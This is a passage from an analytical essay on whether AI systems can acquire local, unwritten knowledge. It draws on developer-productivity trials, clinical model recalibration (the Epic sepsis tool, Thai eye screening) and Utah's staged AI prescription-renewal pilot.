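Missing private records can't explain much of it either, because all three projects develop their code in public. The models could read the code they were changing, and had probably seen much of it in training. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was much weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Since all the models worked on the same projects, these differences seem to reflect general habits more than local knowledge.

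The maintainers rejected 32% of the human changes, which suggests that a project's standard is partly the judgement of whoever reviews the change. No document about the project would contain that judgement. Some of the rejections may be due to the maintainers reviewing old problems without their usual automatic checks.

Each model had only one attempt and got no feedback. Human newcomers usually learn a project's habits by getting comments and trying again. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and newer models may already avoid some of them.

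### Developers who know their own code

METR has also tested what happens when the person using the AI has the local knowledge. In its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

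The slowdown was greater on tasks that developers already knew how to do. Several developers said that AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project, and one compared it to a new contributor. Another said the model had no information about an odd case of compatibility with older versions, which required keeping one particular line of code. The evidence that such gaps caused the slowdown consists mainly of developers' comments. METR also found signs that unreliable output and the large size of the projects contributed.

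Those results are now old. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, 57 developers worked on more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that AI now seemed to save time:

| Group | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
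| 47 new developers, later trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later estimates are probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI would halve the time a developer spends on a fifth of her work and save 4% on the rest. If she holds back that fifth, the trial would record a saving of 4%, although her true saving is about 13%.

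METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot from November 30, avoids this problem by giving everyone the same task of making a model-training script run faster. People using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people using Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This is a 1.8-fold speed-up over an older model, not over working without AI. The design also removes the advantage that made the first trial interesting, because no participant had five years' knowledge of the script.

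Less controlled evidence suggests that developers now get much more from AI, even in code they know. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent thought AI had made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such guesses can be, gave the lowest estimates. Epoch AI studied 7,524 changes that OpenAI had accepted into its public Codex project by June 2026. AI models estimated that, on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's accepted work would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. Estimates made this way are rough, but the changes had passed the project's own review.

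Some of the work seems to have moved to code reviewers. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 companies and found that AI agents increased the amount of code people produced. But reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. We would expect this if agents wrote code without knowing local requirements and colleagues had to supply them afterwards, but ordinary bugs could have the same effect.

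### Notes that nobody kept

Writing up a therapy session seems easier for a language model than changing a million lines of code. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, studied an attempt to automate it at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Therapists there take rough notes during a visit and later turn them into a formal record with four standard headings. Ten of them spent three weeks with each of two tools, Microsoft's Copilot and a small Llama model that the centre had trained further on thousands of its own past records.

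The small model was trained on the centre's own records, which should have given it an advantage in local knowledge. But the archive held only finished records, because therapists didn't normally save their rough notes. The developers used another model to generate made-up notes in their place. Real notes varied far more than a single format could capture. Some therapists wrote sentences, others used symbols, and those who worked in classrooms often wrote almost nothing and relied on memory.

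The results disappointed many of the therapists. One said the software described a child who "was anxious" as one who "has anxiety", which she was not allowed to write. Another found that it put families' reports under the heading for the treatment plan. Several therapists began to write careful notes just for the software, but writing those notes was already most of the work. One stopped using the tool for between half and three quarters of her notes.

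This was a small interview study that did not measure time saved, and both tools are now outdated. A current model would probably not confuse feeling anxious with having an anxiety disorder, but it still couldn't recover an observation the therapist had kept in her head. Knowing more about the organization as a whole would not have been enough either, because much of the local knowledge was held by individuals. The centre had no agreed standard for rough notes, and therapists differed over what a good record looked like.

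### Four ways to supply local knowledge

An organization can give a model its private records directly. If the knowledge is unwritten, someone first has to put it into words or examples, or correct the model's work until the lesson is clear. The main methods differ in their requirements and lasting results.

| Method | What goes in | What lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long prompts and retrieval | Existing documents, either whole or as passages found by a search | The documents, but nothing in the model | The search misses a passage, the model overlooks it, or it is out of date |
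| Written memory | The agent's notes on its earlier attempts | The notes, which staff can read and delete | The agent draws the wrong lesson and repeats it |
| Edited instructions and tools | Checklists, rules and small programs that people or agents revise after mistakes | The revised files, for every later task | Rules pile up, conflict or fit only the cases that prompted them |
| Weight updates | Training examples, often thousands | A changed model | The model loses other abilities, and removing one lesson is hard |

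Retrieval is the natural starting point because it takes effect at once and staff can correct a document as soon as a rule changes. Its weakness is that an agent may have the right document and still use it poorly. Geng and Liu (2026) found in *Parthenon Law* that agents working on legal files met fewer requirements as the files got longer. Giving the agent a short summary of each document made almost no difference, and the worst results came on tasks that depended on exact details. The agent tended to rely on the summary instead of using it to find the right page of the original.

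An agent's written memory can record the results of its own attempts, which no earlier document contains. The bank agents that Tablan and colleagues tested improved greatly this way, but they were repeating the same tasks. A better test of learning on the job would be a long series of different tasks from one organization, in which lessons from the early tasks help with later ones but never contain the answers.

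### Checklists from graded legal work

Parthenon Law is a system for revising instructions and tools. Geng and Liu tested it on the 1,251 public tasks of Harvey's legal benchmark. The model's weights stay fixed, and the system learns in a loop:

1. One agent does the legal work without seeing the grading rubric.
2. A second agent grades the result.
3. A third agent gets an account of the failures, with the names and facts of the case removed. It proposes changes to the written procedures, the checking programs or the reference data, such as court deadlines and holiday calendars.
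4. The system keeps a change only if it is general, any new code passes safety checks, and the score goes up. Otherwise it restores the previous version.

Geng and Liu compared four models with and without the finished system:

| Model | Criteria met, without | Criteria met, with | Tasks completed, without | Tasks completed, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 68.2% | 82.0% | 14 | 42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.6% | 77.8% | 14 | 38 |
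| GPT-5.5 | 79.8% | 89.9% | 47 | 137 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.8% | 90.2% | 148 | 150 |

These gains are large for models whose weights did not change, and they seem to come from checking. With Parthenon, GPT-5.5 ran 16.5 tools or scripts per task instead of 0.2, and missed far fewer facts, figures and dates. The cost per task fell from about $1.51 to $1.29. Sonnet 4.6, a partial exception, met many more criteria but completed only two more tasks.

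It is less clear how much of this gain would carry over to new work. The system has 1,251 written procedures, as many as the benchmark has tasks, so each task may have its own. An automatic check removed answers and case facts from the procedures, but a procedure can still fit a task closely without revealing the answer. Running the system on Harvey's private tasks would show how much of the gain remains.

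Geng and Liu's direct test of the learning loop was also small. It used ten of the hardest tasks and started with no procedures or tools. The best score with GPT-5.4-mini rose from 45.3% to 55.8%, but a system that keeps only its best score can appear to improve by luck. The ten tasks have 545 criteria. If each were an independent coin toss, the score would vary by about two points from run to run, and the best of ten equally good versions would score about three points above their average. Luck could therefore explain some of the 10.5-point rise, but probably not all of it.

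The most important limit on Parthenon's local knowledge is a deliberate rule that forbids the learning agent to store client names, case facts or wording from private documents. The agent can learn to check every deadline against the court's calendar, but not that a particular client always refuses arbitration. Parthenon therefore learns more about how a careful lawyer works in general than about any one firm. A firm could relax the rule in a separate copy for each client, but lessons about one client would stay in that copy.

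### Retraining a released model

*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes the most ambitious of the four methods. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information and runs a news agency, changed the weights of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B through further training. The company wanted to make the model better at law, tax and journalism while having it forget as little as possible.

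| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 73.0% | 78.5% |
| Harvey's legal benchmark | 70.6% | 85.7% |
| Long documents | 53.0% | 75.3% |
| Factual accuracy | 76.2% | 73.7% |
| Coding | 43.9% | 39.9% |

The legal figures presumably give partial credit, since no model completes close to 85% of Harvey's tasks. The gains are much larger than the losses, so changing a model's weights doesn't have to ruin its other abilities. But a company that mainly used the model for programming would still be worse off after the update.

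The final training run took three weeks and cost less than $450,000. The whole programme cost about $40 million, mostly for research and engineering that the company can reuse. Updating the model every month at the price of the final run would cost over $5 million a year in computing alone, far too much for one laboratory's staining method. A smaller update like KidsAbility's is much cheaper, but it still needs examples that represent the real work.

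Thomson also did not learn from its own deployment. Its developers chose the data, trained the model and released the result, much as they would for a new model. In December 2025, Patel expected AI companies to release something they called continual learning within a year. But he thought AI that learns as well as people do might take another five to ten years, with gradual progress until then.

### Reading the whole archive in minutes

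The optimistic reply is that models can make up for this by reading. Patel himself says that an AI worker with human-like abilities could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. He also cites the writer Steven Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly. Patel concludes that if companies are slow to use AI, the models must still lack important abilities.

A model can read an organization's archives much faster than a new employee can. At 250 words a minute, she would need about 17 weeks of full-time reading to get through ten million words, and she would forget most of them. Archives also contain more of the knowledge missing from official documents than one might expect, because people explain themselves when they disagree. A maintainer who rejects a change often says why, and a few hundred such comments could teach a model much of what the project's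 official guide leaves out.

But reading quickly is not enough if accuracy falls as the input grows, as it did in the legal tests. Newer models may well overcome this, but they can't learn from records that don't exist, and KidsAbility's archive was missing the notes its tool needed. The skilled immigrant in Byrnes's example learns her job partly from files and partly by watching colleagues, asking questions and having her mistakes corrected. A model can do some of this too, and each answer it gets turns unwritten knowledge into a record, but someone has to spend time answering.

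Confidentiality limits the use of the records that do exist. KidsAbility removed identifying details from its records before training on them. A hospital or law firm can't normally let every employee read every file, and it has at least as much reason to limit a system that draws on all those files to answer questions. This is a particular problem for an idea that Patel credits to Beren Millidge, in which agents do jobs and bring their lessons back to a central model. A lawyer who changes firms has to keep her old clients' secrets, but she takes her improved judgement with her. Developers would need a dependable way to separate general lessons from confidential information in the same way. Parthenon's rules are one attempt, but they give up most of the local detail.

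A company could test these limits fairly simply. It could give one copy of a model its full archive, and another copy the archive plus ten hours of staff time for questions and corrections. It could then compare both copies with an employee who joined three months ago, using the same work, which none of them had seen before. If the two copies did equally well, unwritten knowledge would matter less than Patel thinks. If the second copy did much better, the company would know roughly how much staff time it takes to supply the missing knowledge. For facts that nobody knows yet, such as how cells will look in a new stain, both copies and the employee would have to wait for the first slides.

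## Adjusting a model to the local population

Some local knowledge is a single number, such as the share of a clinic's patients who have a disease. A model trained elsewhere needs that number to give the right probabilities, because a patient with the same symptoms is less likely to have the disease where it is rare.

### The same alarm in two hospitals

Suppose a model raises an alarm whenever it predicts that a patient has some condition. Doctors use three measures to judge it:

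- **Sensitivity** is the share of patients with the condition who set off the alarm.
- **Specificity** is the share of patients without the condition who don't.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of alarms that are true.

Sensitivity is measured only in patients who have the condition and specificity only in those who do not, so both can stay the same when the model moves to a new hospital. Positive predictive value also depends on the relative sizes of the two groups. The table shows a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity at two hospitals with 1,000 patients each.

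| | 10% have the condition | 1% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 | 10 |
| True alarms | 80 | 8 |
| Patients without the condition | 900 | 990 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Positive predictive value | 47% | 7.5% |

About one in two alarms that a nurse checks at the first hospital is a real case, compared with one in 13 at the second. Nurses at the second hospital may well start to ignore the alarms, even though the model is equally good at telling sick patients from healthy ones at both.

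### Correcting the probabilities

Developers can correct a model's probabilities without retraining it. A common method uses two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\text{logit}(p') = a + b \cdot \text{logit}(p), \qquad \text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here $p$ is the model's original probability and $p'$ is the corrected one. Changing $a$ moves every probability up or down, and setting $b$ below 1 makes extreme predictions more moderate.

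If only the rate of disease has changed, $b$ is 1 and $a$ is the logit of the new rate minus the logit of the old rate. For a move from the first hospital to the second, that is logit(0.01) − logit(0.10), or about −2.4. This divides the odds by 11, so a prediction of 30% (odds of 3 to 7) becomes about 4% (odds of 3 to 77).

The correction gives staff accurate risk estimates, but it doesn't change how patients rank by risk. The second hospital's alarms would still be correct only 7.5% of the time unless it also raised the alarm threshold, which would make it miss more cases.

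The hospital can find $a$ from its own rate of disease alone, but measuring that rate takes a lot of patients if the disease is rare. If the true rate is 1%, the hospital could easily count 6 or 15 cases among 1,000 patients by chance. It would need about 100 cases, or 10,000 patients, to be fairly sure of getting within 20% of the true rate. To estimate $b$ as well, it would need to match predictions with outcomes.

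Changing $a$ alone works only if the model's inputs have the same distribution for sick patients in both places, and likewise for healthy patients. Epic's sepsis tool shows what can happen when these distributions differ, though it also had a problem unrelated to local patients.

### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic built its sepsis tool using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it.

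In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published a test of a sepsis prediction tool on nearly 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an area under the curve of 0.63. The tool sent alerts for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients developed sepsis. About 7% of all the stays involved sepsis, so random alerts would have been right about 7% of the time.

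Singh said Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis but wasn't wrong. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, but a doctor who has already recognized it doesn't need an alert. Epic replied, in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that customers had always been able to tailor the model to their own practice.

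### Leaked information and local mismatch

The poor result could have come from leaked information, meaning inputs that reveal the answer, such as antibiotic orders. It could also have come from local mismatch, if Michigan's patients or practices differed from those at the three original health systems. Developers can fix a leak for every health system at once by changing the inputs, but fixing a mismatch requires data from each one.

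In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the leak by scoring the model on 77,582 stays at one hospital, Michigan, and changing only which of its predictions counted.

| Predictions counted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before any sign that staff were treating or testing for sepsis | 0.47 |

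Local mismatch can't explain this fall, because every row comes from the same hospital. The leak doesn't explain all of it either, because earlier predictions are harder to make. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores and past visits but no doctors' orders. Its score fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two rows, so well over half of the Epic model's final drop might have happened without any leak.

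University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* gives separate evidence of a mismatch. It describes a comparison of nine hospitals with over 800,000 encounters, in which the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. One possible reason is that very sick patients without sepsis look much like patients with it. Changing $a$ wouldn't fix that, because the model would still rank the patients in the wrong order.

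Even so, the first version seems to have been useful in some places. MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, reported that emergency patients got antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital when staff could see the alerts. The study included only emergency patients, whose sepsis is usually easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay.

### Training on each hospital's own records

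Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that the company began advising hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version's from 0.82 to 0.92. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alarm threshold at each site so that the new model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

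| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for an alarm | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

All four sites had already trained the model on their own patients, yet the same score still meant different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Differences in specificity mattered more than differences in the rate of sepsis. MetroHealth's sepsis rate was less than half of Michigan's, but a larger share of its alarms were true because its specificity was much higher. With MetroHealth's specificity, about 39% of Michigan's alarms would have been true.

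It is unclear how much of the improvement came from local training, because Epic changed the design, the inputs and the definition at the same time. None of the four sites tested the new version without local training. A hospital could run that test cheaply by keeping a copy in the background that has not been trained locally.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals, trained the second version locally on about 250,000 encounters. Its two smallest hospitals together had only 102 sepsis cases during the five-and-a-half-month test, so neither could have trained a model like this alone. But the group's model ranked their patients about as well as those at the other seven hospitals, with an AUROC of 0.89. Records from nearby hospitals may therefore be local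 enough to train a model that ranks patients well.

The leak seems smaller in the second version but may remain. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. This is far higher than the first version's 0.47 at Michigan, but the two studies used different definitions and cut-off points.

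### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's eye-screening model had more trouble with the conditions in clinics than with the patients. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Thailand had about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, and patients could wait ten weeks for a result. The model could in principle give a result in ten minutes with over 90% accuracy.

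For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses who used the model at eleven clinics. Lighting varied from clinic to clinic, and some photographs came out dark or blurred. The model rejected many of these as ungradable, including some that clinicians thought they could read. Slow internet connections also delayed results, because the clinics had to upload each image.

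No change to $a$ or $b$ can recover detail from a dark photograph. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains how the researchers changed the procedure instead. At first, every patient with an ungradable image had to see an ophthalmologist, which could mean an unnecessary long trip and a missed day of work. Under the new rule, eye specialists reviewed the image and the patient's records first. As in the Kenyan clinics, the developers used much of what they learned on site to change the workflow.

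The model itself did well on Thai patients. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 people screened at nine sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The model caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the retina specialists who checked the images, with about the same specificity. However, the study left out people whose eyes the staff couldn't photograph, so it provides little evidence about the worst of the practical problems. In 2024, Google licensed the model to partners that aim to provide 6 million screenings in India and Thailand over ten years.

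### Models pretrained on many hospitals' records

Local tuning might matter much less if a model had already been trained on data from almost every kind of hospital. Epic could test this with its Cosmos database, which holds de-identified records of more than 300 million patients. In *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) trained models on Cosmos to predict the next event in a patient's record, much as a language model predicts the next word. The models improved steadily as they got larger and were trained on more data.

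*Curiosity-0826-4B* (Nagarathnam, Benham and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger successor, trained on data from 172 million patients and nearly 10 billion encounters, about 25,000 times as many encounters as Epic used for the first sepsis model. To estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital within 30 days, the model generates 80 possible continuations of the patient's record. If 20 of them include another admission in that period, the estimate is 25%.

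The model predicted readmission with an AUROC of 0.80 without being trained for that task, compared with 0.72 for a model trained specifically for it. This is good evidence that training on broad medical records can replace training for each task.

The study is much weaker evidence about new hospitals. The researchers held back a tenth of the patients for testing but no hospitals, so the model had probably learned from other patients at the same hospitals. They also checked its predictions of death against what happened in the whole population, which can hide local errors. If 2% of patients died at one hospital and 10% at another of the same size, a model that predicted 6% for everyone would look perfectly calibrated overall but be badly wrong at both. The real model should do better, since patients' records contain many clues about how ill they are and how their doctors work. Nagarathnam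 and colleagues say that hospitals still need to validate and calibrate the model locally before routine clinical use.

A better test would leave several health systems out of the training data, as Physical Intelligence did with homes for its robots. Researchers could then compare how the model performs at those systems unchanged, with only $a$ corrected, and after full local training. If correcting $a$ gave nearly all the benefit of full local training, a new hospital would need little more than a count of its cases. But adding more hospitals would not solve the problem that treatment changes the outcomes recorded in medical archives.

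### Putting the local rate in a prompt

With a language model, clinic staff can simply write the local rate of disease into the prompt. Researchers can use the recalibration formula to test whether the model adjusts correctly for that rate, even when nobody knows the true probability for a particular patient. They would give the model the same case twice, saying first that 10% of similar patients have the disease and then that 1% do. The odds in its second answer should be one eleventh of the odds in its first. A model that answers 30% and then 15% adjusts for the local rate, but far too little.

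The test should include long patient files as well as short questions. A model that does the calculation correctly when the prompt looks like a statistics exercise might still overlook the rate when it is one line in fifty pages of notes.

The clinic also has to supply the right rate. For a patient with a three-week cough, that is the share of the clinic's patients with such a cough who turn out to have tuberculosis. If that share is 5% and someone instead enters the rate for the whole town, say 0.2%, the model's odds could come out 26 times too low. A clinic that has never kept count would have to test its coughing patients for a while to get a rate for the prompt.

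## Track records and earned trust

A model that adjusts perfectly to the local rate of tuberculosis is as good on its first day at a clinic as it will be a year later, but nobody there knows that on the first day. So a model that needs no other field experience might still have to earn its users' trust.

Trust in a system has three parts: evidence of how often it gets similar cases right, liability rules that settle who pays and who faces discipline after a mistake, and users' knowledge of when to overrule it. A system can have one of these without the others. In the Kenyan trial, for example, reviewers approved of most of the GPT-4o tool's advice but thought clinicians' responses to it were usually unjustified. US hurricane forecasters had an easier time with Google DeepMind's model because they could score each forecast within days and still issued the official forecast themselves.

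### A permission that grows in stages

In January 2026, an AI health company called Doctronic began renewing prescriptions in Utah. The state has an office that can suspend particular rules while a company tests an AI product. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes what happens when a patient asks for a renewal:

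1. She proves her identity and photographs the label on her medicine.
2. The system checks a prescription network for a more recent prescription.
3. The AI asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, changes in her health and whether the drug is working.
4. It approves 30, 60 or 90 days' supply or passes the case to a doctor.

The AI cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew controlled substances. Doctors check less of its work as the pilot goes on:

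| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The rule for moving to phase two is less exact. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in phase one before phase two can start. The agreement lists what to measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark. A second renewal pilot, by a company called Legion, does have a pass mark. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000. This allows at most four disagreements in the first stage and nine in the second.

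Even a perfect result would leave much uncertainty about rare errors. If doctors found no serious error in 250 independent cases, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). After 1,250 cases without one, the upper limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 serious errors in 100,000 renewals. The first two phases can rule out a system that is often dangerous, but they can't show that a system is as safe as a good doctor if good doctors make such errors only once in several thousand renewals.

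### What the first months showed

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated its disagreements with doctors as posing minor to moderate risk at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found some vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards would protect typical users.

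Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. TechTarget reports that in the rest, the doctor wanted more information, sometimes laboratory results. A second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, which brought the share of recommendations approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a doctor, and reviewers thought it had been too cautious in 31% of those.

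These results are encouraging for a new system, but there are several reasons not to rely on them heavily. The sample is small. If it included 250 requests, the 91% would be based on 180 recommendations, with a margin of error of about four points. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because it covered only the cases in which the first doctor had disagreed with the system.

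It is also hard to say what a good agreement rate would be. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, says that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. If that rate is about 91%, an ordinary doctor would fail Legion's 98% test. Comparing the AI with a second doctor seems fairer than setting a fixed mark, but two doctors can agree and both be wrong. Utah's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could easily miss a symptom it had not asked about.

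The main clinical objection is similar. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately, complaining that it had heard about the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill is a chance to reassess the patient, who might otherwise stay on an outdated treatment for years. The American College of Physicians also objected to AI approving renewals without a doctor reviewing them at the time.

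The state refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That is a good answer about the safety of phase one, but not about the later phases. Doctronic's better reply to the board is that many clinicians already renew prescriptions without contacting the patient. If so, the AI's questions could improve on usual practice even if they fall short of a proper consultation. A fair test would compare its patients with similar patients who renew in the ordinary way, including those who run out of medicine while waiting.

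The pilot was still in phase one in August, seven months after it began. Fierce Healthcare reports that doctors will check only 10% of cases in phase two, but the agreement requires them to check every decision for 1,000 patients. The state can amend the plan in writing. If it lowered the requirement to 10%, doctors would check decisions for only about 100 patients in that phase, and the move to phase three would be much harder to justify.

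### Who answers for a mistake

Doctronic says it has a first-of-its-kind malpractice policy for its AI. But in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says it is unclear whether the company would bear the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally does. Courts have rarely had to decide this question. The policy may ensure there is money to pay a claim, but it doesn't determine who was at fault.

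Utah's agreement leaves patients free to sue the company. It also protects doctors from state discipline when they are involved only as the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorized. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) complains that licensed clinicians in general remain liable for their work while AI health companies try to avoid equal accountability. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, though the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

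*Docs' AI angst* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors when an AI product they use as intended injures a patient. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and publish performance data. These changes would give companies a stronger reason to find errors, but they could weaken doctors' reason to look for them if using a product "as intended" doesn't include checking its output.

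Liability can also affect whether doctors overrule an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that researchers have found that doctors who disagree with AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. A doctor who knows this may follow advice she thinks is wrong. Her agreement would then make the system's record look better without being evidence that the advice was right.

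### Whether a new model inherits the old one's record

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals, since reviewers often found it too cautious. The tuned system would differ from the one the reviewers checked. The agreement allows for such changes, including training on clinical outcomes, but its phases depend on the number of patients, not the version of the system. The company could therefore introduce a new version at patient 251, when doctors no longer check renewals in advance.

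A new AI product in Utah does have to start again. The state's permission covers "a specific AI product", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When Nolla Health won approval for AI to issue first prescriptions for acne treatments, it reported that clinicians had agreed with over 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Doctors must still approve the system's prescriptions for the first 100 patients and review those for another 500 afterwards, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026).

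Two audits from 2026 show how often the same problem arises in research. For *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models. For the 12,668 they could score, they used an index that combines many benchmarks to compare the tested models with the best one available at the time of testing. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about four points a year.

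Most papers didn't state when testing took place, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The estimated dates may be too late, which would exaggerate the gap, or researchers who report dates may also tend to choose better models. Even by the smaller figure, a typical study tested a weaker model than the best available.

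In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 studies published between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model each study tested was a median of 281 days old at publication. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In 35 of the studies, at least one tested model family already had a successor, and only three had clearly repeated any of their tests on a newer model. Iacono chose the studies by hand for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field. Only seven of the studies identified the exact version they tested, which makes it hard for a hospital to tell whether the evidence applies to its own model.

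A model's record seems to carry over at least partly to its successor, because newer models usually score higher. If it never did, much of this research would not apply to current models by the time it appeared. Iacono cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 made about 45% fewer factual errors than GPT-4o on queries resembling real web searches. GPT-5.6 also gained 11 points over GPT-5.5 on a test of professional medical tasks. These comparisons changed prompts and tools as well as models, but it would be odd to treat a successor as completely unknown.

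However, a better average can hide new mistakes, as when a software update led Waymo's driverless cars to pass stopped school buses. Errors can also shift to places where users don't look for them. Suppose an old model makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 cases, mostly about kidney disease, and doctors have learned to catch 18 of them. A new model makes only ten, but they are spread across subjects where the doctors aren't used to seeing errors, and they catch five. The number of mistakes that reach patients rises from two to five, even though the new model makes half as many. In this example, the old model's record is still a reasonable guide to the new model's overall performance, but the doctors have to relearn when to overrule it.

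A sensible compromise would be to run the new model on the old cases. If Doctronic had stored 1,250 reviewed cases and a new version decided 5% of them differently, doctors would have to examine about 63. This would be far less work than starting again and would catch many new errors. Rerunning old cases would not fully test how the new version interviews patients, because the stored answers are replies to the old version's questions. A short period of advance review with new patients could test that.

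### Doctors who did not wait

The strongest evidence that AI can spread without a formal track record is that professionals already use general models on their own initiative. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about 2024 in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decision-making, and another in which adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Scott Alexander, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says the figure for doctors feels right. He and his colleagues often type in a treatment plan and ask the model whether it has any problems.

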